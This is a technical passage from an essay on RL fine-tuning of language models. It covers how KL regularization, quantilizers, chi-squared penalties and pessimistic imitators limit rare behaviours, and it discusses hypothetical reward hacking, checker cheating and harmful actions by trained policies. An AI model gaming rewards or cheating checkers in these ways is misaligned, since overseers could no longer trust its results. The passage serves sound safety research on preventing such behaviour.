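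One study trained Qwen2.5-3B and drew 320 answers to each of 150 new problems at several points in the run. The answers covered 9.7% of the valid solutions before training, 33.7% at step 50 and 11.1% at step 275. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 0.1% to 5.1% and then to 28.5% at the same points. The untrained model's coverage was low partly because it rarely used the required format. Even so, coverage grew and then shrank, which a simple account of training inside a fixed boundary doesn't capture.

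Zhou and Li tested whether the late model could still carry out the missing solutions by giving it the beginning of one, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and letting it continue. For openings it rarely chose, its rate of reaching a valid solution of that type rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. The step-50 model reached only 11.3% with the same help, so training had improved the later arithmetic while making these openings less likely. Consistent with this, the log-probability of solutions from the early model fell by 4.50 nats per token in the opening and by 0.28 in the rest.

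The missing solutions had become rare modes of the trained model. Blending some of the late model's weights with those from step 50 raised its coverage by 37% without lowering its single-attempt accuracy. On longer mathematics problems, mistakes after the opening of a solution became a second cause of failure. A behaviour that no longer appears in the samples can therefore still be easy to recover, which matters when developers wanted to remove it.

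Higher accuracy also does not always require the same loss of breadth. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with *DAPO* solved 40.8% of one set of problems on the first attempt, and a version trained on example solutions solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the *DAPO* version solved 55.2% and the version trained on example solutions solved 66.9%. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) trained a theorem-proving model to approximate the filtered model, using divergences between reverse and forward KL. The versions closest to forward KL proved more theorems within 256 attempts than any other method they compared.

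Kruszewski and colleagues blame the loss of diversity in ordinary training on reverse KL, although GX-Chen and colleagues found that a flexible enough policy can minimise reverse KL and keep every mode. The alternative that Kruszewski and colleagues propose still needs successful samples. It uses an estimate of how often the base model solves each problem, and it learns nothing from a problem if no sample is correct.

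### Ten steps at 5% each

The policy changes during training, so the samples don't all come from the base model, as the repaired argument assumes they do. Suppose a task has ten steps and the base model has an independent 5% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting all ten right is 0.05^10, or about one in 10 trillion (a log-probability of about −30 nats). A million attempts would have only about a one in 10 million chance of including a complete success.

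Suppose the program gives a reward of 0.1 for each correct step before the first mistake, rather than 1 for completing all ten. The first step succeeds about once in 20 attempts, so a batch of 64 has a 96% chance of containing at least one success. Once training makes that step reliable, the second step also succeeds about once in 20 attempts, up from one in 400, and training can reinforce it in turn. Finding all ten steps for the first time takes only about 200 attempts in total, plus the attempts needed to make each one reliable.

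The optimal policy π* is nearly the same under both kinds of reward. At β = 0.01, it completes all ten steps more than 99% of the time under either. When the reward comes only at the end, however, training has no practical way to find this optimum by direct sampling. Neither the base probability of the finished behaviour nor its KL determines whether training has a workable route to it.

Partial rewards can come from a program that runs many separate tests, a learned reward model that gives somewhat better answers higher scores, or easier problems that need only the first few steps. To judge whether training could reach a rare behaviour, a developer therefore has to know how much reward its parts receive. A scheme with ten necessary parts is much harder to learn if it is rewarded only after the last part than if every part is rewarded a little.

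### Thirty nats by selection and by training

An older forum discussion centers on the same figure of 30 nats. Buck (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, doubted that reinforcement learning is any worse than filtering methods such as best-of-n sampling. A commenter, davidad, objected that human writing that looks well-reasoned also tends to be right. He argued that filtering keeps that link, whereas reinforcement learning directly optimizes for looking well-reasoned and can break it.

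Another participant in the discussion claimed that reinforcement learning, unlike sampling, could reach outputs with zero probability under the base model. Someone pointed out in reply that this is false for language models without top-p sampling or rounding errors, but conceded that the point was pedantic. Reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences with a log-probability of −30 nats or below under the base model, while nobody will ever draw the e^30 (about 10 trillion) samples needed to find them by best-of-n.

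The comparison holds for a behaviour with a total probability of e^−30, like the ten steps above. It overstates the difference for exact sentences, since many ordinary ones are just as improbable.

One commenter answered that equal selection pressure can still lead to different solutions. Suppose each output has a score X, which the developer can measure, and a true quality Y, and the two are correlated. The output with the highest X among 1,000 will usually have a high Y too. Training could instead change the model so that a typical output has an equally high X, but Y might then stay the same, depending on which parameters changed. Both commenters agreed on this, although neither was sure whether RLHF in practice raises both X and Y or only X.

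In this example, the KL penalty can help preserve the link with quality. Let X and Y be normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. Outputs at the 99.9th percentile of X have an average Y about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Moving the whole distribution to that level of X, with Y rising in proportion, takes 4.8 nats of KL. Moving X alone takes 13.3 nats, because it produces combinations of X and Y that used to be rare. A policy optimized for high X at the lowest KL would therefore raise Y too. Training without a KL penalty doesn't favor the lower-KL change, and a network might be unable to make it. In the same discussion, Sam Marks describes a toy model of this second problem, where training shifts weight to a component that is persuasive but not truthful.

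LawrenceC, another commenter, gives a case where the penalty doesn't help. A million ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence has a reward of 100,000. Only about one in 10,000 of the sentences with a reward above 99 is adversarial. But if all the sentences start out equally likely, π* gives the adversarial one more than half of the probability unless β is above roughly 7,200. At that β, the best ordinary sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst, so the reward has almost no effect on which ordinary sentence is chosen.

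Finite sampling gives best-of-n lasting protection here, because each new answer is drawn from the same base model. With 1,000 draws per answer, best-of-n finds the adversarial sentence about once in 1,000 answers. Finite sampling protects training only until the sentence is first drawn. A run of a million samples has a 63% chance of drawing it at least once, and an update with such a large reward would make it more likely in every later batch.

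### Outputs that training never samples

Shared parameters also let training raise the probability of outputs that it never samples. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyze this in a simplified model. At each step of a solution, the policy picks one of several fixed operations, and a checker tests only the final answer. In long addition, for example, each operation produces the next digit or carry.

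The policy has one adjustable score for each operation at each step, and that score applies to every prompt. An update from a few successful sums therefore raises the score of the right operation on all other sums, including sums that were never sampled. This model has generalisation built in, and real networks share parameters in a less orderly way. The model is still a counterexample to the assumption that an answer has to appear in a sample before training can make it likely.

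Whether an operation gains or loses depends on what Barzilai and colleagues call the task-advantage ratio:

probability of success if the policy picks the operation / probability of success if it does not

On average, training reinforces an operation with a ratio above one and suppresses an operation with a ratio below one. If the right operation at every step keeps a ratio above one by a fixed margin, and every wrong operation stays below one, the policy learns the whole solution. The number of updates this takes grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, not exponentially. The proof omits a KL penalty because it would limit how far the model could adapt.

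The number of updates leaves out an important part of the computation, because the procedure redraws each answer until one passes the checker and the theorem does not count the failed draws. We can calculate the number of failed draws for the ten-step task in a case that Barzilai and colleagues analyse, where each wrong step multiplies the chance of a correct final answer by λ.

| λ, the chance of recovering from a wrong step | Initial success rate | Attempts per success | Task-advantage ratio of a right step |
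|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37% | 3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 630 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 4 in a billion | 240 million | 10 |
| 0 | 1 in 10 trillion | 10 trillion | infinite |

Successes are common when mistakes are easy to recover from, but each gives only weak evidence about which steps were right. If a single mistake is fatal, a success identifies every right step, but none will ever occur in training. Of the four cases, λ = 0.9 is the easiest to learn from final answers alone. At any given step, the right choice then appears in 5.5% of successes, compared with 5% of all attempts, and about 20,000 attempts are enough to tell that difference from chance. At λ = 0.5 the share rises to 9.5%, but successes are so much rarer that the same test takes at least three times as many attempts.

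### When successes carry no useful signal

Frequent success is not enough for learning if the rewards contain almost no information about which steps were right. Barzilai and colleagues illustrate this with parity, where the policy must find which of d bits count towards a hidden rule. Any wrong choice of bits still gives the correct answer half the time by chance. If the policy starts by choosing at random, the right decision about one bit has a task-advantage ratio of only 1 + 1/2^(d−1), because it helps only when all the other decisions are right too. For 20 bits, the ratio exceeds 1 by about two in a million, and it would take roughly a trillion attempts to distinguish that from noise.

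Successes can also steer the policy away from a solution it samples often. In another example from Barzilai and colleagues, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the policy writes two digits. Writing "1 1" is always correct, writing "2 2" is correct only when the prompt is 1, and every other answer is wrong. The policy cannot treat the two prompts differently, and it initially writes 1 with probability p at each step.

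An answer that starts with 1 succeeds when the second digit is also 1, which has probability p. An answer that starts with 2 succeeds when the second digit is 2 and the prompt is 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. These probabilities are equal at p = 1/3. A base model with p = 0.4 learns to write "1 1" and is always right. With p = 0.3, starting with 1 succeeds 30% of the time and starting with 2 succeeds 35% of the time, so training moves the model towards "2 2", which is right only half the time. Training eliminates "1 1" even though it made up 9% of that model's initial samples, frequent enough to pass any sampling threshold.

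## Constraints that limit rare behaviours more tightly than KL

People who cite the support argument usually want assurance that a behaviour the base model almost never shows will stay rare after training. Neither the support guarantee nor finite sampling provides this. A more useful guarantee would limit how much more common a rare behaviour can become.

The simplest one is a cap on the density ratio, which is the policy's probability for an output divided by the base model's. Suppose π(y) ≤ C × π0(y) for every output y. Adding this up over all the outputs that show a behaviour A, with total base probability p, gives

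π(A) ≤ C × p

With C = 100, a behaviour that the base model produces once in a million answers can appear at most once in 10,000 of the policy's answers. The cap also limits harms that nobody has thought of, because for any non-negative measure of harm, the policy's average is at most C times the base model's.

### Quantilizers

The standard design with such a cap is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer ranks the base model's outputs by reward, keeps the best ones until they hold a fraction q of the base probability, and samples from those in their original proportions. Each output it keeps becomes 1/q times as probable, so the cap C is 1/q. No policy with the same cap has a higher average reward, because the quantilizer applies the full multiplier to the highest-scoring outputs.

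MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, illustrates the problem using an agent that must make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. If the base policy is an ordinary trader who causes a crash once in a million trades, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes a crash at most once in 10,000 trades. Its KL from the base policy is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Another policy with the same KL could cause a crash in 38% of its trades.

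A program can approximate a quantilizer by drawing n outputs from the base model and choosing one of the best k at random. This raises no output's probability by more than a factor of n/k, because each draw is chosen with probability at most 1/k. Best-of-n sampling is the case k = 1, which is why it raised a one-in-a-million behaviour so much less than other policies with the same KL.

The cap limits rare successes as much as rare harms. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1% solves it at most 1% of the time. Lowering q doesn't always help when the reward is flawed. Kwa and colleagues study a policy that samples only outputs with a reward above some threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error in the reward is independent of true utility and has a heavy tail, while utility has a sufficiently lighter one, average utility falls back to the base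 model's level as the threshold rises, because the highest scores then come almost entirely from errors. If the error's tail is light enough and utility has no upper limit, average utility grows without limit.

### The cap that π* obeys

The earlier limit on how far π* can raise an output's probability is also a density-ratio cap. The ratio for an output is exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and Z is the base model's average of exp(r/β), which cannot be lower than exp(r_min/β). Therefore

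π*(y) / π0(y) ≤ exp( (r_max − r_min) / β )

With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a one-in-a-million behaviour can rise to 2.2%. When β is below about 0.072, C exceeds a million and the cap no longer restricts that behaviour.

A tighter cap applies to tasks that the base model already does well. If a share s of its outputs earn the highest reward, Z is at least s × exp(r_max/β), so no output can become more than 1/s times as probable, however small β is. A model that passes a checker half the time can therefore at most double its rate of cheating under π*. If it passes once in 10,000 attempts, the cap is a factor of 10,000.

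Trained policies can exceed this cap. In Dymetman's five-output example, the base model was correct half the time, so the cap was 2. The policy that always gave the first output raised that output's probability tenfold, from 0.10 to 1.

### The chi-squared bound

Chi-squared divergence restricts the density ratio without setting a maximum for each output:

χ²(π||π0) = Σ π0(y) × ( π(y)/π0(y) − 1 )²

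Expanding the square gives 1 + χ² = Σ π(y)² / π0(y), which is the average density ratio over outputs drawn from the policy. To bound a behaviour A, write π(y) as ( π(y)/√π0(y) ) × √π0(y), sum over the outputs in A, and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

π(A) ≤ √( Σ π(y)²/π0(y) ) × √( Σ π0(y) ) ≤ √( p × (1 + χ²) )

Here both sums run over A, and extending the first to all outputs gives the final step.

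The KL, the chi-squared divergence and the cap can all be expressed in nats. KL is the average log ratio, ln(1 + χ²) is the log of the average ratio, and ln C is the log of the highest ratio allowed. For any policy, the KL is at most ln(1 + χ²), which is at most ln C. The table sets each to 10 nats.

| Frequency under the base model | Highest frequency with KL = 10 | With 1 + χ² = e^10 | With C = e^10 |
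|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 | 90% | 47% | 22% |
| One in a million | 76% | 15% | 2.2% |
| One in a trillion | 39% | 0.015% | 0.000002% |

Making a one-in-a-million behaviour certain takes 13.8 nats whether measured by KL, the chi-squared scale or the cap. The measures differ most when the behaviour becomes only occasional. Raising its probability to 1% takes 0.08 nats of KL, but 4.6 on the chi-squared scale and 9.2 for the cap.

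Averaging over prompts also dilutes the tighter measures less. The earlier policy that always cheated on one prompt in 1,000 had an average KL of only 0.014 nats, but its average χ² is about 1,000, or 6.9 nats on this scale. A cap that applies to every prompt involves no averaging, so C would have to be a million to permit the cheating.

A limit on χ² also prevents the unbounded reward gains behind catastrophic Goodhart, provided that rewards have finite variance under the base model. By the same inequality, the gain in average reward is at most √χ² times the standard deviation of those rewards. In the earlier construction with a tail of 1/t³, KL goes to zero as t grows, but χ² keeps increasing, at about 100t. If the tail is heavy enough to make the variance infinite, such as 1/t^1.5, the gain can be unbounded even under a χ² limit. A density-ratio cap still bounds the gain in that case,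 as long as the base model's average reward is finite.

These constraints also block harmless changes that are spread over a long answer. Suppose training changes a model's style by raising the probability of one word from 50% to 60% at each of 1,000 independent choices between two words. The KL is 20 nats, ln(1 + χ²) is 39, and the smallest cap that permits the policy has ln C = 182. A cap on each token would remove this difficulty, but token ratios multiply, so a limit of 1.01 per token allows a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens.

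### Training with a chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared divergence to prevent reward hacking, which they define as optimising a proxy reward until the true reward falls below the base policy's. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of ρ over what the base policy does. If we measure both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, their theorem is

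true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) × χ² ) ) / ρ

With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees that the true reward has risen. At 1 + χ² = e^10, the gain would have to exceed 89 standard deviations. If the highest possible proxy score is five standard deviations above the base average, the theorem can guarantee an improvement only when χ² is below 69, or about 4.2 nats on the scale above, which limits the guarantee to fairly cautious training.

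For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often each policy reaches each situation, not just what it chooses there. In a simulation of insulin treatment, slightly smaller doses hardly changed the distribution of choices but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

They tested both penalties in five environments. For the chatbot, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength, where higher is better. The agents' penalties apply to the situations the agents reach.

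| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Insulin treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Either penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Chi-squared did better in four environments, but the difference was large only in the grid. For the chatbot, the gap of 0.13 was smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 among the KL runs. Choosing the best strength also requires the true reward, which developers don't have. The chi-squared penalty tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which is more useful to them.

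*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) studies training on a fixed set of human comparisons. A reward model fitted to the base model's answers is accurate on average over those answers, but may be badly wrong on answers the policy favours. Its average error on the policy's answers is at most √(1 + χ²) times its root-mean-square error on the base model's. If 1 + χ², which is the density ratio averaged over the policy's answers, equals 100, the average error can be up to ten times that root-mean-square error.

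Huang and colleagues modify Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO assumes that an output's reward is β log z plus a constant, where z is the output's density ratio. Huang and colleagues replace log z with z + log z, which amounts to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. They keep the KL term because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation.

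Under the combined penalty, large density ratios grow roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. If R is the range of rewards, the cap on the optimal policy's density ratio falls from exp(R/β) to about 1 + R/β. For rewards between 0 and 1, the new cap is about 11 at β = 0.1 and 1,001 at β = 0.001. Even at the smaller β, a behaviour that starts at one in a million can reach a probability of only about 0.1%.

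One of their examples shows how this helps when the reward estimate is wrong. A safe answer has a base probability of one half and a reward of one half. Two rare answers, X and Y, each have a base probability of 1 in 2,000. X has a reward of 1, while Y and all the remaining answers have a reward of 0. A set of 1,000 comparisons has about a 14% chance of containing neither X nor Y, in which case the data can't show which is better. If training settles on Y at β = 0.05, DPO's policy gives Y 96% of the time, while the new method's policy gives Y 0.5% of the time and the safe answer 99%. DPO does better with a larger β, but it gives the safe answer at most about 94% of the time.

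Huang and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise posts. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to measure how often each trained model's summaries beat a baseline's.

| β | Passes through the data | New method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
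| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The large differences come from settings that suit DPO badly. The same β restrains the policy much more strongly in the new method, whose policy also stayed closer to the base model in KL. With each method at its best setting in the table, the two differ by 0.7 percentage points, less than either standard error. The experiment supports the claim that the new method tolerates long training and a small β, but not the claim that it produces better summaries than well-tuned DPO.

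The stronger combined penalty makes it harder to teach a model something it rarely succeeds at. Raising a success rate from one in 10,000 to 90% requires a β of about 0.00011 with the combined penalty, compared with the 0.088 calculated earlier for the KL penalty alone. As the initial success rate falls, 1/β has to grow in proportion to the rarity of success under the combined penalty, but only with the logarithm of that rarity under the KL penalty.

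### Why total variation distance does worse

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If it is at most c, then π(A) ≤ p + c. A limit of 10% therefore allows a behaviour to reach 10% even if its probability under the base model is one in a trillion or zero. Any limit on KL would keep a behaviour with zero base probability at zero.

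Cohen and colleagues prove that the best policy under this limit makes only utility-maximising actions more probable. If it made any other action more probable, moving a little of that added probability to an optimal action would increase the expected utility without increasing the distance. The distance depends only on how much probability moves, so the limit doesn't favour more ordinary actions, which is a problem when the highest-scoring behaviour is dangerous.

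A very tight limit can still be useful. With c = 0.1%, the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour can't exceed about 0.1%, whereas a KL of 10 nats allows it to reach 76%. But a limit this tight would block most ordinary improvement. Raising a success rate from 10% to 90% requires a total variation distance of at least 0.8, but can require as little as 1.8 nats of KL.

### An imitator that takes the minimum

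All these constraints measure distance from the base model, so they inherit its errors. In the earlier button example, a density-ratio cap of 10 would still let a policy press the button 10% of the time, even though the person never presses it. Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base model instead, using a pessimistic imitator from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda.

The pessimistic imitator goes through its models of the demonstrator from most to least probable and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight so far, including its own. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it, instead of averaging over all the models. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks the demonstrator for help. In the example below, α is 0.2, so it keeps models 1 and 2 but drops model 3, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1.

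| | Weight | Write the report | Check the figures | Press the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Bayesian average | | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

The Bayesian imitator presses the button 9% of the time. The pessimistic imitator asks for help 20% of the time. It never presses the button, because one plausible model assigns zero probability to the person pressing it.

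The guarantee assumes that the true description of the demonstrator is among the models. If α is less than δ times that description's initial weight, the description stays among the kept models forever with a probability of at least 1 − δ. When it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so a policy's KL from the imitator is at least as large as its KL from the demonstrator. For example, a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. The support guarantee is substantive here because the imitator, and any policy with a finite KL from it, gives zero probability to anything the demonstrator would never do.

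It also handles the earlier example of a program that predicts honest work until the first power cut and endless key-pressing afterwards. If α is small enough to keep both this program and the honest one, the minimum is zero for every action after the power fails, because each program gives zero probability to what the other predicts. The imitator then asks for help.

However, the imitator may have to ask often. A person is complicated, so the true description starts with a tiny weight, and α has to be smaller still. Many wrong models then stay in the set until the data rules them out. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. The probability therefore falls towards zero, but possibly slowly. If it fell as 1/t^0.4, for example, the imitator would make about 6,600 requests in the first million steps.

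The policy trained against this imitator must also be allowed to stop. If the imitator's probabilities add up to 0.8 at every step, a policy that always acts has a KL of at least 0.22 nats per step, or 223 nats over 1,000 steps. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the policy decline to act and suggest that it ask a person when it does. Giving unfinished sequences a utility of zero would encourage the policy to act whenever its KL limit allows.

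Nobody knows how to build a practical version. The exact method must track every program that might describe the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate this set of programs, but they are reluctant to endorse doing so where failure could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. They also accept that the method would block useful actions that no demonstrator would take. They expect it to allow performance somewhat above human level but not the best possible.

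Even an exact version would still rely on KL, which only weakly limits things that people do rarely. If the demonstrators cheat once in a million attempts, a policy within 10 nats of them could cheat in 76% of attempts. Replacing the KL limit with a density-ratio cap of C relative to the pessimistic imitator would keep the policy's cheating rate to at most C times the demonstrators' rate, but it would put the same limit on how often the policy uses their rarest good ideas.
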